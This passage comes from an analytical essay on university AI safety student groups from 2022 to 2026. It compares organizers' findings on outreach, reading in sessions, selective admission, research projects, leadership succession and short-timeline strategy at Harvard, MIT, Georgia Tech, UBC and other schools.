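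Lorenz was especially worried about programmes for high-school students. The college thread was not a programme, but a high-school student started it, and one organizer gave the student advice based partly on what MAIA needed. The commenter who mentioned the 20% chance reminded the student that they might do something else entirely, which Lorenz would probably have liked.

The essay received 121 points, and most of the replies were sympathetic. The most upvoted came from Vilfredo's Ghost, who had joined the movement relatively late in life and was uncomfortable with how strongly younger members wanted jobs at its organizations. The commenter partly blamed the organizations for encouraging everyone to apply, since a large pool helps them find the best person but wastes unsuccessful applicants' time. The commenter proposed making hiring less time-consuming and somewhat discouraging people from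 applying endlessly.

Vilfredo's Ghost had also once told a college-aged member that the movement's collapse would be inconvenient but not devastating, since the principles mattered more. The member was visibly offended. SiebeRozendal replied that the movement and the principles both matter, because people need to act on the principles in a coordinated way.

Milena Canzler, a community-builder in Germany, gave the most practical answer. Canzler thought effective altruism's informal hierarchies and its emphasis on networking and ambition made it more likely than other systems to produce people who wanted to stay inside it or who burned out trying to prove themselves. The German team tried to run its university outreach as a professional network with some room for friendship. Canzler advised young people to work only with a contract, take holidays, find an experienced mentor, try jobs outside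 the movement and have friends who had nothing to do with it. Student organizers can give this advice for free, but members who study, eat and socialize in the group's office may find the advice about friends hard to follow.

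## What other organizers found, 2023 to 2026

By 2024 about 70 universities had AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier, and organizers elsewhere were writing up their own results. Few of them mention the Harvard–MIT retrospective, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. A 2023 cost-effectiveness model links to it, but the accounts from Georgia Tech, British Columbia and Oxford and the 2024 review of 13 groups do not. These organizers still faced the same choices, so their results are relevant to the 2022 advice.

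The 2024 review collected the most opinions. It began in June with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. The coordinators then asked 11 universities for a retrospective of about two pages, and seven sent one. They wanted each group to write its own account first, so that one group's opinions wouldn't simply spread to the others. In August, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run these groups. These are the votes closest to the 2022 advice (some totals include half votes):

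| Claim | Agree | Disagree | Harvard and MIT in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows should do the readings in the session | 9 | 2 | Gave the same advice |
| Introductory fellowships should accept under half of applicants, say | 9 | 2 | Credited a high admissions bar |
| Advertising should mention extinction or catastrophe | 9 | 0.5 | Led with the technical problems |
| Research projects are a good next step after the introduction | 7 | 5 | Ran them, but one organizer preferred upskilling where mentors were scarce |
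| Introductory fellowships should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 | Kept coding separate |
| Groups should hold socials every week or two | all | none | Held them weekly, run by Bashkansky |

The votes show only what organizers believed. Nobody tested the claims by comparing attendance at groups that did and didn't follow each one, and people who attend the same workshops probably pick up opinions from each other.

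### Technical outreach

Later organizers agreed with the 2022 authors about where to advertise. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv reported that mailing lists for particular majors and degree levels gave the best return at Georgia Tech in the 2024–25 academic year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh reported that department newsletters were by far the most effective method in their group's first year at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Stalls at two club fairs added about 100 interested people but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

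Organizers agreed less about what to say. Unlike the 2022 authors, the 2024 voters overwhelmingly wanted advertising to mention catastrophic risk, but they rejected, by 8 to 3.5, a claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible even if that meant sounding "doomy". A group can mention the risk without sounding gloomy by leading with interpretability and stating plainly why the work matters.

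UBC's experience suggests that being clear about a group's focus on catastrophic risks matters. The founders cared most about extinction and other catastrophes but also welcomed people concerned about bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Most of the members who came were interested in present-day harms, and the founders ended up in disagreements over what the group should discuss. They advised new groups to start small, establish the focus on large-scale risks, and expand later. Organizers at the University of Buenos Aires had a better experience saying little about catastrophe at first and letting the course material introduce it. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular.

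Some groups have since moved away from the purely technical pitch. MAIA now describes itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI" and has hundreds of members. At Georgia Tech, Khire and colleagues found that audiences struggled with talks explaining technical papers, and they are changing the fellowship to spend more time on strategy and the case for AI safety. The 2022 organizers had wanted to bring technical material forward. Students have heard far more about AI since then, so a pitch that avoided frightening people in 2022 may now seem evasive.

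### Introductory groups

Of the 2022 advice, having participants read during the session has the most support, although many groups, perhaps most, still assigned the reading as homework in 2024. UBC's introductory groups of six to eight met for two hours over dinner, with about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. The founders thought they retained participants well compared with other groups, possibly because few UBC clubs offer free meals. Georgia Tech's fellows often skipped the required readings in 2025–26, and its organizers are now considering longer sessions that include the reading. In Buenos Aires, most participants did read beforehand but almost nobody did the exercises, so assigning reading as homework can work for some groups.

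The 2022 governance fellowships kept many more of their members than the technical introduction, and Georgia Tech later saw a similar gap. Its policy groups finished 2025–26 at 85% of their starting size and its technical groups at 50%. Georgia Tech accepted about 43 policy fellows and 126 technical fellows that year, so the 2022 gap was probably not just chance from having only 15 people in governance. The difference may still reflect who applied, since 9 of the 22 policy fellows Georgia Tech accepted in the autumn were not students.

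Mukobi had asked in 2022 whether ten people per group was too many. Khire and colleagues think five or six is best, but because people leave, they recommend starting technical groups with 10 to 12 and policy groups with six to eight. By that reasoning, ten was about right, given that half would leave.

It is much less clear that introductory groups change careers. At the first and last sessions of UBC's autumn programme, participants anonymously rated from one to five how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, but the median stayed at 3.5.

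As with the Harvard survey, even this small rise may come entirely from people leaving. If the final 16 had all answered the first survey and none had changed their answer, a starting average of 2.67 among the six missing people would explain the rise, and that is quite plausible for people who lost interest. Josh, who had hoped good arguments would be enough to redirect many students, concluded that the programme probably had at most a modest effect.

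The founders knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety and guessed that the group was part of the reason some of them chose that work. But some people who came to the group needed little persuading. One man, whom Lucy met at a dance class, already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He attended the group's events and later got into both MATS, a research training programme, and a fellowship at Anthropic.

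Georgia Tech's results also suggest that a fellowship is better at finding interested people than at getting people interested. Over 90% of its organizers and engaged members in 2024–25 had been fellows, but under 20% of fellows became engaged members. The fellowship's 16 groups of six to eight had places for 96 to 128 people, so at most about 25 became engaged members. The following year, more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. Khire and colleagues observed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in the field had expressed interest early.

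Organizers disagree more about social events than the unanimous 2024 vote suggests. UBC's founders recommended socials over their fortnightly discussion group, where participants' views varied so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding. Georgia Tech is cutting back on socials that have no specific purpose, after a mixer with another student organization produced no results. But it plans to take each new fellowship group to a coffee shop early in the term, which is closer to Bashkansky's socials.

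### Selective admission

The 2024 organizers favoured selective fellowships but voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation. They also liked applications that take at least 15 minutes, since people who won't spend that long are more likely to drop out.

Georgia Tech's experience is a reason for caution. The organizers there accepted about 39% of technical applicants in autumn 2025 and 77% the following spring, when fewer people applied. Khire and colleagues concluded they had turned away several great applicants in the autumn for lack of space, and now recommend running more groups when there are enough promising people. The same organizers ran the same programme at two very different acceptance rates, which was a good opportunity to test the admissions bar. But they published only one attendance figure for the whole year, so outsiders can't tell whether the more selective term had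 better retention.

They put more weight on selecting people after admission, as the 2022 authors had done with their most engaged students. The leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with new people. One leader invited Parv to dinner and recruited him as an organizer within about a week. Parv later completed the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. His success is striking, but organizers who concentrate on the most capable students will have impressive alumni even if their attention does little to help them.

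### Research and upskilling

Georgia Tech's experience casts doubt on the Harvard and MIT organizer's 2022 view that upskilling is much easier to do well than research. In March 2025 Georgia Tech's AI safety group started study groups based on ARENA, a demanding course for future alignment research engineers. Eight people had joined when Yixiong and Parv wrote their report, and most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers. Khire and colleagues later closed the programme because only two of about 40 participants still worked with the group. They had offered mentorship only on request, and concluded that a demanding curriculum "cannot be hosted in a low contact way". They now run single workshops of two or three hours.

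UBC's group gave its students more help, and few dropped out. It accepted 15 of 26 applicants and met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks, with dinner. The facilitator, a PhD student called Justice, had already worked through the material and was there to answer questions. But students covered only half of the first chapter. Justice believed that groups elsewhere, which met for eight hours a week, typically got halfway through the next chapter.

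Upskilling therefore still requires experienced people, but facilitating it takes less expertise than mentoring research. Justice thought that anyone who had completed the exercises and knew the programming library PyTorch well could facilitate.

Student research went no better without close supervision. UBC offered an optional project during a mid-term break, and no one did it. It later held a project day without mentors the week before final exams, and two people came. At Georgia Tech, organizers mentored six projects themselves and expect two to produce publishable work, both much later than planned. Participants and organizers mostly blamed a lack of time.

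An organizer at the University of Chicago reported more success in a reply to Yixiong and Parv. Experienced organizers there manage the projects, and outside mentors contribute a little time. The organizer thought this was especially useful for first-years with no research experience, because SPAR, a programme that matches students with research mentors, would probably turn them down. A Georgia Tech organizer answered that under 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them lacked research experience, and that a first publication in AI safety was more valuable. A group can check how common this experience is on its own campus by asking applicants what research they have done.

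### Organizers' time and succession

The 2022 advice to get one or two programmes right before adding more has held up well. Most organizers in the 2024 review strongly agreed with it. UBC's founders tried to do too much after more than 50 people came to their launch event, and found that every programme took longer than they had planned.

A student who ran Oxford's group for a year had the same problem and attributed it partly to recruitment. The group set out to attract technical students interested in safety research and succeeded, but these students found research more interesting and higher in status than community-building. When the group needed a new leader, few members wanted the job or were organized enough to do it well. The student was already busy and not excited about running the group, but took over because it seemed no one else would.

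Members took on projects they liked, while the leader handled most of the posters, room bookings and attendance lists. The student kept the previous year's plan without much thought, assuming that smarter people had already worked it out. The next handover went well, which the student attributed to luck.

Harvard recruited similarly, and the 2022 retrospective doesn't discuss this risk. Paid operations staff and help from CBAI probably protected the group from it. Other groups have to find people who like organizing. Georgia Tech now gives prospective organizers a two-week trial of operational work and pairs new team members with experienced ones. Yixiong and Parv also recommended written guides and contact lists for successors, arguing that a group will probably achieve more after its current leaders leave than under them.

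Students started an AI safety group at the University of Southern California in autumn 2022. In July 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) listed the university as a priority school without a group. The 2022 group has presumably closed, or become so inactive that people looking for it couldn't find it.

Funding for space also varies between groups. Open Philanthropy recommended $612,470 for MAIA's operating costs and office space, which addressed a suspected cause of MIT's high dropout rate in 2022. Georgia Tech got a dedicated conference room for free after its organizers met individually with about eight professors, an example that other groups can follow much more easily. The 2024 organizers voted 8 to 3 that most large groups do too little outreach to faculty, and Georgia Tech's experience supports that view.

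### Short timelines and new groups

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, posted in early 2025, questioned an assumption behind all this advice, arguing that students might not have time to become useful. Commenters call its author Josh, and he is probably the UBC co-founder. The post cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his work on AI timelines, of a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. Josh argued that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete at that point, so field-building would have to produce results before then.

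He concluded that groups should prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and that organizers already doing useful research should protect their time for it. He still wanted groups to plan for succession, because timelines might be longer than expected and a group that has shut down is hard to restart.

A commenter objected that people with little experience had often produced some of the best safety work, and that undergraduates might be the better choice over two years. Another regretted much of the time they had spent starting a college group, because they thought their direct work had done far more good. Georgia Tech's organizers mostly agreed with Josh and planned to market less to undergraduates. They estimated that a good first-year needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students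 only need to change their research topic.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 model from the Center for AI Safety, helps show how much depends on timing. It estimated how many additional years of safety research a programme would produce, adjusted for the researcher's ability, role and productivity and for the topic's relevance. In its simplest example, each of ten students has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work for 58 years. If none of them would otherwise have worked on anything relevant to safety, the programme produces 0.02 × 58 × 10, or 11.6, research years. At a cost of $200,000, that is 58 research years per million dollars.

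The full model includes a hypothetical student group with a budget of $350,000, based on HAIST, MAIA and Stanford's group. The student group scored 140 adjusted research years per million dollars, compared with 170 for funding an exceptionally able scientist directly for a year. The model discounts the value of research by 20% for each year it is delayed. The student group did relatively well partly because some of its members were PhD students who would start research soon. It ranked first among the student programmes with a very high discount rate and tied for last with a very low one.

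This supports Josh's emphasis on graduate students, but only if the model's inputs are roughly right. They came from surveys of practitioners and guesses by the center's staff, and the post uses none of the 2022 fellowship's enrolment or retention figures. The center warned that the estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research matters. The model is therefore not evidence that the Harvard or MIT group was worth its cost.

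Chin and Rodskog took almost the opposite approach to Josh. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative looks for students who could start groups in autumn 2026. They counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They thought many capable students had never considered starting one, didn't know help was available, or were put off by the work and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. The initiative helps students find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder, a fellowship for group organizers run by the field-building organization Kairos, which also funds the initiative. Kairos has taken over most of Open Philanthropy's funding of university AI safety groups as well.

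The disagreement depends largely on how long training takes. Chin and Rodskog wrote that top students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. If so, a group founded in autumn 2026 could matter even on short timelines. The Chicago organizer thought very junior students took more than three years to reach an organization doing good research, so those who joined such a group at its founding would get there in 2029 or later.

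Chin and Rodskog gave no figures for how many students move so quickly. They cited a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers, but it left out everyone who attended a group and went into something else. UBC's seven or so alumni, some of whom might have entered the field anyway, are probably a better guide to what a new group can expect.

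Students still hear the case for urgency at the Harvard and MIT groups' events. At their joint workshop in March 2026, edwardf8 heard several speakers suggest that AI might automate their research within two or three years. He argued with other participants about whether an academic career would have enough impact, a question Bashkansky and Wu had also discussed, and left still planning to go to graduate school.

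### The Harvard group after 2024

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team still runs an eight-week introductory fellowship every semester and summer, including spring 2026. It says it has typically received over a hundred applications a semester and accepted about half, which is not much stricter than in 2022.

AISST members' research has grown far more than the group's fellowship. Rowan Wang, an undergraduate, contributed to one of the summer 2024 works that AISST listed, a method that interrupts a language model when it begins to produce harmful output. Another undergraduate, Cole Salvador, was the sole author of a report on requiring government approval for large AI projects.

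However, the full list is a generous measure of what a student group can produce. Nine of the papers involved Marks, by then a researcher at Anthropic, or Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a Harvard postdoc, and three of Verdun's were about medical scans. The undergraduates' work is better evidence that the group had become a good place for students to do research.

Harvard now teaches some of what the group used to provide alone. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, describes Barak's autumn 2025 course. The organizers received 274 expressions of interest and admitted about 70 students, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates. To apply, students replicated a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. Those admitted later recreated another safety paper with a small change,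 and finished with a research paper and poster. The class produced about 23 final projects, with up to $500 available for each.

Student groups had struggled to get even a few projects finished. The course had a professor, four teaching assistants, compulsory project meetings and academic credit, so students had much stronger reasons to finish. The head teaching assistant spent a lot of time on the course and still thought the projects should have started earlier. The 2022 organizers had thought the same about their research programme.

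In an anonymous survey answered by 21 students, some reported more interest in safety research, while others said the course had confirmed their existing interests. The course couldn't take everyone, and about 200 people who expressed interest did not end up in it. The student group's fellowship is still the easier way into AI safety for them and for anyone without the background to replicate a paper before the first lecture.
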